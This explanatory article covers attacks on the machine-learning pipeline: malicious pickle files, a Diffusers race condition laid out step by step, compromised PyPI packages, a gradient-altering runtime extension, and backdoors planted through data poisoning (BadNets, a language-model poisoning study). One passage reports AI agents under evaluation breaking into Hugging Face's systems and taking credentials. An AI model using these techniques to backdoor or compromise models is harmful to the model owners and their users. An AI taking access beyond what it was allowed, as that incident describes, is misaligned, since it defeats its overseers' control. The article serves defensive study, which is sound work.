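# Backdoors, Model Removal and Hostile Model Instances: Attacks through the Machine-Learning Pipeline

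## How a model gets from data to a working machine

A machine-learning model is software whose behavior comes mainly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Before a model can guide a robot or read a medical scan, people have to gather data, train the model, save it as files, move the files between computers and install them where the model will be used. These steps and the systems involved make up the model's pipeline. An attacker who gains access to any part of the pipeline may be able to alter the data, change or delete the files, or get the owner to accept a model that the attacker controls. Security specialists often call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches the victim through something that other people supplied or handled.

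### Models and their weights

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many connected simple units called nodes. A node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result to the next nodes. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, usually plus a constant. In a network that handles camera images, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the final outputs might be scores for "person", "pallet" and "empty floor". For a given image, the weights determine which score is highest.

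Training sets a network's weights. A program runs labeled examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the finished model is used on new data without labels. Running a finished model on a new input is called inference, and it ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

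Nobody can read a rule off a model's weights the way a programmer reads a line of code. Ordinary software keeps sensitive information at specific places in memory, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned over all its weighted connections. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) identifies this difference as the root of the security problem. Changes to a few weights may have little noticeable effect, but past some threshold they can alter the model's behavior dramatically.

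Models are hard to repair for the same reason. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) point out that a flaw in ordinary software usually comes from a programming mistake that a programmer can correct locally, while a flaw in a model can seldom be corrected this way. Their example is a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. OpenAI could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model, but it judged the bug too minor to justify the estimated cost of $4.6 million.

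### A warehouse robot, stage by stage

A hypothetical company runs forty wheeled robots in a warehouse. The robots carry bins along aisles where people also walk, so each needs a vision model to detect people, pallets and shelving in its camera images. The company cannot train such a model from scratch, so it starts with one that someone else has trained.

**The download.** An engineer finds a model on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models for anyone to download. The engineer downloads a model artifact, the stored files that make up a model: the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layout, and often accompanying code. (A language model's artifact also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into units, and templates that lay out the input.) By using the model, the company trusts many people it doesn't know. The original developer chose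 the training images, perhaps millions of them from the open web, where anyone can publish a picture. The uploader, or a thief with the uploader's password, could have changed the weights before posting them. Someone who controlled the hub's storage could change them afterwards.

The usual check at this point is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if even one weight changes. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) lists both among the checks in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that the cyber-security and intelligence agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026. The agencies caution that a matching hash proves only that the file is the one the source published. The hash still matches if the developer's images were bad or the uploader tampered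 with the weights before publishing the file.

For that reason the agencies also want provenance, meaning verifiable records of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it along the way. They say the more thorough methods of tracking provenance are still under development. They also recommend file formats that hold weights but no executable code, because some other formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, advise opening any pre-trained model on an isolated machine.

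**Fine-tuning.** The downloaded model was trained on many images of streets and living rooms but none of aisles like these. So the company collects 20,000 images from its own robots, pays a contractor to draw boxes around the people and pallets, and trains the model further on them. This extra training of an existing model for a particular task is called fine-tuning. It costs much less than training a new model from scratch, and it builds on whatever is already in the weights, including any flaws.

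Here the company relies on its own staff, the contractor, the image store and the training software. Anyone with write access to the image store can alter pictures or labels. Smith and Ingram add a less obvious route through the programs that crop, scale and normalize the images before training, where a compromised software library could quietly add noise to every picture without changing the originals. Poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training data so that the model learns something an attacker wants.

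The joint guidance recommends that companies quarantine outside data on an isolated system, scan it and move it inward only after it passes. Staff should then check the images for obvious errors. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that records each data source with its version, origin, hashes and every transformation. It also asks developers to fix the exact version of each software library and to sign checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, so that the next training stage starts from a verified copy. The company cannot tell from any of these measures whether the contractor labeled the images honestly, because a falsely labeled image can still have a valid hash.

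**Testing and the registry.** The engineers test the fine-tuned model on images that they kept out of training. Suppose it finds 98 of every 100 people in those images, and the engineers approve it. The approved version goes into a model registry, the company's store of approved versions, from which its systems fetch them. The joint guidance calls for verifying and testing the model again with every new version, before that version enters the registry.

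Tests compare a model's outputs with reference data, and the results can't be trusted if an attacker has altered that data too. Ordinary test pictures also show only how a model handles ordinary pictures, so a model that scores well may still misbehave when a rare object or pattern appears.

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, an account of security tests by IBM's X-Force Red team, distinguishes the registry, which tracks versions fit for use, from the artifact storage that usually sits behind it, which holds the files that training runs produce. On Amazon's SageMaker platform, Hawkins needed only read permissions to copy a registered model. To replace its files, he needed write permission on the storage but only read permission on SageMaker. An attacker can therefore change the file an approval record points to without changing the record. The logins for such systems turn up in shared folders,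 internal wikis, public code sites and the notebooks in which data scientists write their training code, and an attacker who finds one has the same access as the employee it belongs to.

To defend against this, the warehouse company can limit who can write to either system, keep a tamper-evident log of every change, and have each system compare the file's hash with the approved one before using the file. The hash check catches a swap even when the other two measures have failed, as long as the attacker cannot also change the approved hash.

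**Conversion.** The robots have smaller processors than the training computers, so an engineer converts the model to run on them. One common step is quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number. If the conversion program divides every weight by 0.01 and rounds, 0.123 and 0.118 both become 12. A model with 25 million weights shrinks from about 100 megabytes to 25, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The engineer may also prune weights that contribute little and translate the file into the format the robots' software reads.

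Converting the model produces a different model, with different numbers and therefore a different hash, and the approval in the registry applied only to the old one. The company now also has to trust the conversion program, its supplier and the engineer who runs it, any of which could change the result. Smith and Ingram list errors, inconsistencies and malicious modification among the risks of moving between formats, and researchers have shown that attackers can exploit quantization itself. Because the robots never run the full-size model, the sensible check is to repeat the tests on the converted file and then sign that file.

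Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty. Lohn and Hoffman observe that a vendor of ordinary software can publish one hash because every user gets the same file, but models fitted to each user differ from one another and from the base model. No outside party can say what the hash of the warehouse model should be, so the company has to produce its own evidence of the correct hash at each step where the weights change.

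**The update.** At night the robots fetch the new version from an update server. The people who configured them trust that server and the holder of the signing key. Whoever controls either can send the same file to all forty machines at once. The joint guidance recommends that equipment of this kind use signed drivers and firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and verified boot, in which a device checks its software's signatures as it starts. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for brain-computer interfaces, also warns that an attacker can corrupt firmware during a routine update, and says devices should refuse any firmware that a verified party has not signed.

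These checks may not cover a model file sent separately from the firmware unless the company extends them to it. A signature also has the same limit as a hash. If someone altered the model before the company signed it, the robots will accept the altered model as genuine.

**Operation.** Each robot runs the model on its camera images many times a second. The model is connected to cameras, a route planner, motors and brakes, and whether a wrong output can hurt anybody depends on how the rest of the robot responds. Some companies would keep a large model on a server and have the robots send images to it, in which case they also trust the network connection and whoever runs the server. The normal safeguard is to monitor inputs and outputs for anything unusual. Engineers also repeat the performance tests, because a warehouse changes over time and accuracy can decline without an attack.

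### Pipeline flaws and ordinary mistakes

A pipeline flaw is a weakness that lets someone without authority change the data, code, files or connections a model depends on. Examples include an open storage folder and an update server that accepts unsigned files. Insiders can exploit these flaws too. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a malicious insider who can manipulate weights because the storage permissions are wrong or the signing is inadequate.

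Models also make mistakes when no one has attacked them. For example, a robot may fail to recognize a worker in a dark raincoat. If the training set contained hardly any dark raincoats, the cause is poor data, and the joint guidance marks low-quality or biased data as "not an intentional attack". Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue likewise excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. But if the contractor's former employee still had a working login and used it to relabel raincoats as shelving, someone has exploited a flaw in the company's pipeline. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so the company can tell them apart only from records of who changed what, if it kept them.

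Evasion attacks are also distinct, because they can work even when the pipeline has no flaws. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters its input, for instance by putting a pattern on a pallet that makes the model misread it. Smith and Ingram think that attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the academic literature, but they assume that the attacker already has access to the system. Their view is a judgment from a survey, not a measured comparison, and it depends heavily on that assumption, since pipeline flaws are what give an attacker access.

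### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists classify harm to a system by the property it violates: integrity, availability or confidentiality. Integrity means that the data and the model are what their owner approved and do what the owner intends. Relabeling the raincoats violated it. Availability means that people and processes can get timely and reliable use of the system. If someone deletes the model from the registry and the robots cannot load it in the morning, availability is lost, although nobody has made the model give a wrong answer. Poisoning can also cause a loss of availability by making the model too inaccurate to use. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training images and other restricted information stay with those entitled to them. A thief who copies the warehouse model breaches confidentiality even though the original keeps working. Vassilev and colleagues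 classify breaches of confidentiality under "privacy", the term more common in research on attacks against machine learning.

One intrusion can affect all three. According to Hawkins, an attacker who steals a model can, among other things, work out inputs that fool it or add hidden behavior before passing it on. A breach of confidentiality can therefore enable an attack on integrity.

An attack through the pipeline can end in three ways for the warehouse company. The robots may run the right model, which still gets its usual good scores but contains behavior that an attacker hid in it (a backdoor). Someone may have deleted or disabled the right model (model removal) or put a different one where the company stores or loads it (model replacement). Or the company may run, or connect its robots to, a model that it trusts but an attacker controls (a hostile model instance). These outcomes can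 overlap, since a replacement may have a backdoor, and a replacement that the attacker controls becomes a hostile instance once the robots load it.

"Instance" here means a model or a running copy of one, which is close to how Lohn and Hoffman use it when they write of individually fine-tuned instances. In machine learning, the word also often means a single data point, such as one labeled photograph out of the 20,000. The warehouse normally has one approved model and forty running instances of it. An attacker who can reach only one robot may be able to replace that robot's copy and leave the other thirty-nine unchanged.

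## Flaws that let an attacker into the pipeline

An attacker who wants to change or steal the warehouse company's model first has to reach it. Most published attacks do this through weaknesses that security specialists know from other software, such as files that run code when opened, checks that miss what they should cover, libraries that someone has tampered with, and badly guarded logins. How much the attacker gains depends on the weakness. An attacker who takes control of one engineer's laptop may gain only a computer for mining cryptocurrency. But a password saved on that laptop may also open the company's model storage, and an attacker who can write to that storage may be able to reach all forty robots.

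### Files that run code when a program opens them

Saving a model means turning the objects in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes, a step called serialization. Loading the model reverses this step. Most machine-learning software is written in Python, which has its own serialization format, pickle. PyTorch, a major library for training neural networks, has long used pickle in its standard save function.

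A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. Some instructions store values such as numbers or text, and others tell Python to call a named library function with those values. To rebuild a table of weights, for example, the file names a function that creates tables and supplies the table's shape and numbers. This lets pickle rebuild almost any object, but the format doesn't limit which functions a file may name. If an attacker's file names a function that runs system commands, Python will call it while loading the model. The rest of the file can then rebuild a genuine model, so the engineer who opened it notices nothing wrong.

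The attacker's code has the same permissions as the person or program that loaded the file. On a laptop it can usually read the owner's files and saved passwords, and on a server it may have access to much more. In security tests on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms, Hawkins replaced a stored pickle model with one containing a hidden command. On Amazon's platform, the command opened a remote session on the server once someone deployed the model, so an attacker could take over the server with only permission to write to a storage folder.

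Other formats have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight common ways of saving Python models that let an attacker insert code. Attackers have used pickle in practice: Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and more turned up a year later. The format is still common. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickle files, reports 9,544 pickle-based models from a survey of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which people publish models. (One repository can hold several model files, so these numbers don't necessarily give a percentage.)

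One defense is a restricted loader, which runs only operations its makers have approved. According to *DITTO*, restricted loaders often reject harmless models too. Hugging Face relies on a scanner that inspects files and reports suspicious function calls.

Scanners commonly work from a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous, and can miss any harmful function that isn't on it. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated this with test files. One used a less common Python library to write to a file of the attacker's choosing. ModelScan, which inspects a model without running it, had no entry for that library, and ModelTracer, which runs the model and records what it does, didn't count writing to a file as malicious. Another test file reached a harmful function through a module that ModelScan allowed. ModelTracer caught it, but only after the harmful call had happened. The researchers reported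 the gaps to the scanners' makers. Even if the makers close them, anyone maintaining a denylist still has to anticipate every function on the victim's machine that could do damage.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. In December 2024 two scanners marked genuine models from Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software, as malicious. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, traced the alarms to an ordinary Python function for looking up part of an object, which the models used legitimately. An attacker could use the same function to find something harmful, so a scanner would have to work out what the instructions do together. *DITTO* criticizes existing scanners for looking mainly at the form of the instructions.

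The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type and shape of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies them into memory without calling any function named in the file. The joint guidance recommends this sort of format.

The protection covers only the loading of the safetensors file itself. If an attacker has already backdoored the weights, the file will store them like any others. A repository may also offer a pickle copy of the same model, and an engineer who loads that copy gets no protection.

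Attackers can exploit old file formats even in new software. Keras, another widely used library, introduced a "safe mode" that blocks code hidden in custom parts of a model. Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still opens models from version 2.12 or earlier with the old, unsafe code, so an attacker can get around safe mode by supplying an old-format model. Many repositories also contain Python programs next to the weights, and these need a separate check.

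### Checks separated from the code they should cover

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The Hacker News put its downloads at more than 8.1 million in July 2026. The library assembles each model from several parts, and a repository can include its own Python program to do this. Because running a stranger's program is risky, Diffusers has a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. When it is off, the library should refuse to load a repository that contains such a program and tell the user which file to inspect.

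In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) showed that Diffusers could run the program anyway. Their findings and those of a GitHub user called Vancir have three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All three flaws arose because Diffusers worked in two phases. It first downloaded the repository and checked it for custom code. It then reread the configuration file from the copy on disk and ran any code it found there, without a second check.

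The flaw in CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. Diffusers made two separate requests to the hub, each of which fetched whatever version of the repository was newest at that moment. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the sequence:

1. Diffusers requests the configuration file. The file mentions no custom code, so the check passes.
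2. The attacker publishes a new version of the repository, with a malicious program and a configuration file that points to it.
3. Diffusers requests the rest of the repository and receives the new version.
4. Diffusers reads the new configuration file and runs the program.

The attacker has to act between the two requests. Zaban and Shani measured this gap at about 0.3 seconds in local tests, while the OSV entry gives about 0.5. Timing the attack to hit one chosen victim is close to impossible, but someone who controls a popular repository could keep switching between the clean and malicious versions and catch some users by chance.

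Suppose 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, so that about 0.12 downloads begin each second. If the gap is 0.3 seconds, each switch would catch an average of 0.035 downloads, and an attacker who switched once a minute would catch roughly 50 people a day. But if the malicious version stayed up for one second each time, about 170 other people would begin their downloads during those seconds. The check would work for them and show an error message about the custom code, and some of them would probably report it.

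Users could avoid this attack by requesting a specific version of the repository, because both requests then fetched the same files. People who already had all the files on their machines were also safe, because Diffusers didn't make the second request in their case. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while the others, which are easier to exploit, each scored 8.8.

Exploiting CVE-2026-44827 did not depend on timing. When a user didn't name a custom program, the check let the load proceed as though there were none. But the loader turned the missing name into text and looked for a file with that name. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, an attacker only had to publish a repository containing such a file and wait for someone to load the repository. The file could build on one of the library's genuine components, so the victim would also get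 a working model.

OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three further cases covered by CVE-2026-44513. In the first, the user took the model from one repository and the custom program from another, and the check examined the wrong repository's files. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download phase, including the check, and would run either a custom program from the hub or custom parts stored with the model.

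All the variants work because Hugging Face put the check in the download phase, when it belonged at the point where Python loads the code. Version 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026, moved it there. Zaban and Shani trace every variant to the two separate requests, and The Hacker News repeats this. But only CVE-2026-45804 depends on those requests, and some of the others don't download the model at all.

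Zaban and Shani also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. In some cases, a repository's owner can change its code just after a user agrees to run it. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway.

In all of these cases the attacker can run code on any machine that loads the repository. Companies often build Diffusers into their production systems, so the first machine compromised may be a server inside the company network. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the flaws but don't report any real attack that used them.

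### Compromised dependencies and build systems

Machine-learning programs rely on many libraries written by other people. Python programs usually get theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store where anyone can publish. In late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. A test version of PyTorch used a genuine package of that name from a different store, but the standard installer gave priority to the one on PyPI. Smith and Ingram report that the false package collected usernames, files from home directories and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a computer passes to its programs, and they often include passwords and access keys.

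Two years later an attacker got into a genuine package, the Ultralytics library. It detects objects in images, so the warehouse company might well use it for its robots. An automated build system on GitHub packaged each new version of the library and published it to PyPI. According to Schulz and colleagues, in December 2024 the attacker submitted two proposed changes with a command hidden in their branch names, and the build system ran it. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attack targeted the build cache, where the system keeps files for reuse. The attack put malicious code into two official releases, and that code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

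The developers published clean versions, but an old access token for PyPI still worked, and the attacker used it to publish two more malicious versions. One of them sent the attacker the environment variables of each machine that loaded it. Schulz and colleagues found the website that received the data. It kept only the first 100 messages for each operating system, and the Linux quota filled in 43 seconds. The messages came from about 50 runs of the package, 44 on GitHub's build machines, four on Amazon's SageMaker and two on Google Colab, a service for running notebooks. Schulz and colleagues found no sign of a malicious model in the attack, but the attacker had obtained environment variables from machines that people use to build software and train models.

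This attack also exposed a limit of provenance records. The first two malicious releases had valid records because PyPI could verify that they came from the project's own build system. The later two had no such records, which helped investigators spot them. An installer that required valid provenance would have rejected the later releases but accepted the first two.

LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface, suffered a larger attack on 24 March 2026, starting at 10:39 UTC (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). Attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build system, and through it obtained a token for publishing to PyPI. They used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, which searched each victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging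 in to other computers. Datadog Security Labs also dates the attack to 24 March 2026, but *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly dates it to 2024.

Sources disagree about how far the malicious versions spread. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. These counts average about 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so the sources differ mainly on how long the versions were available. It is safer for companies checking whether the attack affected them to assume a long period. LiteLLM advises checking any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. The number of victims is also uncertain, because an automated system may download the same package many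 times.

The attack spread quickly because many systems install whatever version is newest. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations did so. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which allowed the bad releases. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies, were not affected because it specified fixed versions.

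PyPI recommends that developers do the same and record a hash for each package. It also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. Such a delay would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI quarantined them within hours. However, it also holds back urgent security fixes unless developers make an exception for them.

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM mainly wanted credentials. If they steal another project's publishing token, they can put malicious code in that project too and use it to steal more credentials. Three days later, the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reports that the attackers altered any models, though some of the stolen cloud credentials may have given them the access to do so.

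### Weak access control on training and serving systems

The damage a stolen login can do depends on what the company lets its user access. Hawkins describes a scenario from IBM's security tests in which a data scientist's login gave access to a notebook on Microsoft Azure. The notebook contained, in plain text, the password for a separate server that held the company's model registry. The testers could use that password to copy the models.

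In another scenario, the testers found an access token on a shared drive and used it to edit the company's training code. Training systems often fetch the latest code and run it automatically, so the edited code ran on a cloud machine. There, the testers could look for more passwords in the environment variables. Someone who can edit training code may also be able to influence every model the company trains from then on, without touching the models already stored.

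Serving systems, which run finished models and answer users' requests, also have weaknesses. Zaban and Shani mention earlier work at their company, Zafran, on flaws in two products for building AI applications. Flaws in Chainlit exposed cloud access keys, and a flaw in Dify let attackers secretly read other customers' data. Smith and Ingram describe a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. One of its components, meant for arithmetic, could run an attacker's text as Python code.

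In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset and took credentials. Zaban and Shani say OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models under evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered any public models or datasets.

### Are these just ordinary software bugs?

A reader could reasonably object that very little of this is specific to AI. NVD classifies the Diffusers flaw as code injection, a category that applies to all kinds of software. Programmers have known for decades about gaps between checking something and using it. Pickle can endanger any Python program that loads untrusted files, and a stolen PyPI token works just as well on a telephone package as on LiteLLM. The Ultralytics and LiteLLM attackers wanted computing power and credentials, which they could have taken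 from many other kinds of company.

This account of how attackers get in is largely right. Working habits in machine learning do make some of the flaws more dangerous, because people routinely download large files from strangers and treat them as plain data. Smith and Ingram say that the field has concentrated on model performance and paid less attention to security.

The objection is weaker for what an attacker can do once inside. An attacker may try to make a model less accurate, slow it down or flood its users with false alarms instead of stealing files. Rahaman and colleagues tested a subtler possibility using runtime extensions. A runtime is the software that carries out a neural network's calculations on a particular processor. Chip makers and others write extensions so that the same model can run on different hardware. To save time, these extensions work directly on the numbers in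 memory.

Rahaman and colleagues wrote a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, which is widely used to run models and can also train them. The extension could read and alter gradients, the numbers that training software uses to adjust a model's weights, before the software applied them. It could therefore affect what the model learned without changing the company's own training code.

In the main experiment, the attacker also placed an image with an invisible mark in the training data. When the extension detected the mark, it increased the image's influence on the weights and repeated the effect in later steps. One marked image was enough to create a backdoor that responded to its trigger (the pattern that activates it) in more than 97 percent of trials on three standard image collections. Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension. A valid signature wouldn't have helped either, because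 signing doesn't check what the extension does to the gradients.

The researchers installed the extension themselves, though. A real attacker would first have to persuade or trick a company into installing it. The researchers cite the LiteLLM attack as evidence that this can happen, but the attackers in that case stole credentials and did not interfere with training. What an extension can access also depends on the system. PyTorch gives outside code narrower access to the gradients, and an extension for Nvidia's TensorRT, which only runs finished models, receives just the inputs to its own operation.

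A successful attack of this kind would be harder to clean up than an ordinary intrusion. After the LiteLLM attack, victims could remove the package, replace their passwords and check their machines for anything the attackers had left behind. But removing a malicious runtime extension would not undo the changes it had made to a model's weights. The warehouse company would have to identify which models it had trained while the extension was installed, then either retrain them on data it trusted or find a way to test them for hidden behavior.

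## Backdoors planted through training data

The malicious runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues built had to be installed on the computer that trained the model. An attacker with much less access can get a similar result by supplying some of the training data. This creates a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object, a phrase, a file path or anything else the model can detect in its input.

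### Defining and measuring a backdoor

Research on backdoors in neural networks largely began with three researchers at New York University. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, compared a backdoored model, F, with a model F* that someone trained honestly for the same task. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. F has a backdoor if it meets two conditions:

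- When P(x) = 0, F is right about as often as F*.
- When P(x) = 1, F gives an answer l(x) that the attacker chose and that differs from F*(x).

Few backdoors work every time, so researchers report how often each condition holds:

clean accuracy = correct answers on clean inputs ÷ clean inputs tested

attack success rate = attacker's chosen answers on triggered inputs ÷ triggered inputs tested

Suppose an attacker has trained the warehouse company's vision model to report "empty floor" when a worker wears a small yellow sticker. On 1,000 ordinary images, the model is right 979 times, a clean accuracy of 97.9 percent. A model trained without the backdoor gets 981 right, a difference too small to worry an engineer. On 200 images of workers with the sticker, the backdoored model reports "empty floor" 188 times, an attack success rate of 94 percent.

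The clean model should be tested on those 200 images too. If it also misses six of the workers, then 3 of the 94 percentage points are not due to the attack. This correction can be large. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to sort security alerts into benign and malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice to the training data, all labeled benign. Both poisoned models then labeled all of Alice's malicious test alerts benign. When trained on clean data alone, Qwen3 had mislabeled 71 percent of these alerts and Llama 3.1 had mislabeled 20 percent. The poison therefore added 29 points for Qwen3 and 80 for Llama 3.1.

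Clean accuracy can also mislead. Both poisoned models scored 82.7 percent, but about 85 percent of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that labelled every alert benign would have scored about as well and also passed all of Alice's alerts. A separate figure for malicious alerts from other users would show whether the name made the difference, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't give one. A third measure, near-trigger accuracy, helps with this problem. It is the share of inputs with something similar to the trigger, such as the name Alicia, on which the model still behaves normally.

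An attacker can also poison training data without planting a backdoor, either to make a model worse at everything, which ordinary tests would reveal, or to make it misclassify one particular picture. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside its main one. Like the main task, it extends to new inputs, so the sticker works even on workers who appear in none of the training images.

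An adversarial example, the altered input in an evasion attack, exploits a weakness already present in an honestly trained model. Its maker has to search for a pattern that works, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose almost any pattern and train the model to respond to it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that both attacks require altering the input, but a backdoor also requires tampering with training. They conclude that a backdoor with a large trigger is pointless, because an adversarial pattern covering 2 to 10 percent of an image can often have the same effect. By their argument, backdoors are worth the extra effort mainly when the trigger is small or hard to notice.

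Accidental defects, such as the missed raincoats, can look much like backdoors from the outside, because data that nobody has tampered with can contain coincidences that act like triggers. With an accidental defect, though, nobody chose the trigger or the wrong answer.

### Why ordinary training learns the trigger

Gu and colleagues began by copying some of the training images in a set of handwritten digits. In each copy they brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals were always dark, and gave the image a false label. They then trained a standard network on the originals and copies together, and repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. In the worst case, the error rate on clean digits rose by 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09 percent of images with the bright pixel. Poisoned images could make up as little as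 10 percent of the training set.

The training program could not distinguish the false labels from true ones, and responding to the bright pixel reduced the error on the poisoned examples.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Imagine a network that reads traffic signs and has a node whose value, t, is 1 when a picture contains a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. The network's score for "speed limit" includes the product w × t, where the weight w starts at zero. For a stop sign, the rest of the score adds up to −5. The network turns a total score z into a probability p with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), so it gives "speed limit" a probability of about 0.7 percent. After each training image, the program changes w by

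0.1 × (y − p) × t

where y is 1 if the image's label is "speed limit" and 0 if it isn't, and 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. A clean image has no sticker, so t is 0 and w doesn't change. A stop sign with a sticker and the false label "speed limit" raises w by about 0.099 at first, and by a little less each time as p grows. If the other weights stay fixed, w reaches 5 after about 60 such images, and the network is then as likely as not to call a stop sign with a sticker a speed-limit sign. It takes about 60 whether the set contains a thousand clean images or a million.

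A real network doesn't begin with a node that detects stickers, and most of its weights serve several purposes, so training on clean images disturbs what it has learned about a trigger. But Gu and colleagues found something close to such a node in their own networks. Two of the digit networks had developed filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across an image) that responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of nodes in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present.

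They trained those networks on 8,612 images of American road signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the network without a backdoor. However, the network with the bomb trigger recognized only 76.3 percent of clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3 percent, and a user who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the drop. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and took a single photograph with no cars nearby. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

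The last experiment is relevant to companies that fine-tune downloaded models, as the warehouse company does. Gu and colleagues started with a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs. Its trigger caused random wrong labels, so it correctly classified only 1.3 percent of triggered signs. They then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6 percent of those with the trigger. When the American network had no backdoor, the trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Retraining on clean data greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

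The attacker in these experiments was a dishonest training contractor who had full control of the process and could adjust the training settings when an attack didn't work. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset has a harder job.

### How much poison a language model needs

Large language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text. This would make large models hard to attack, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. The sticker calculation suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their percentage.

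In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

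The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The exact threshold between the two is unknown. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the attack required no more poisoned documents.

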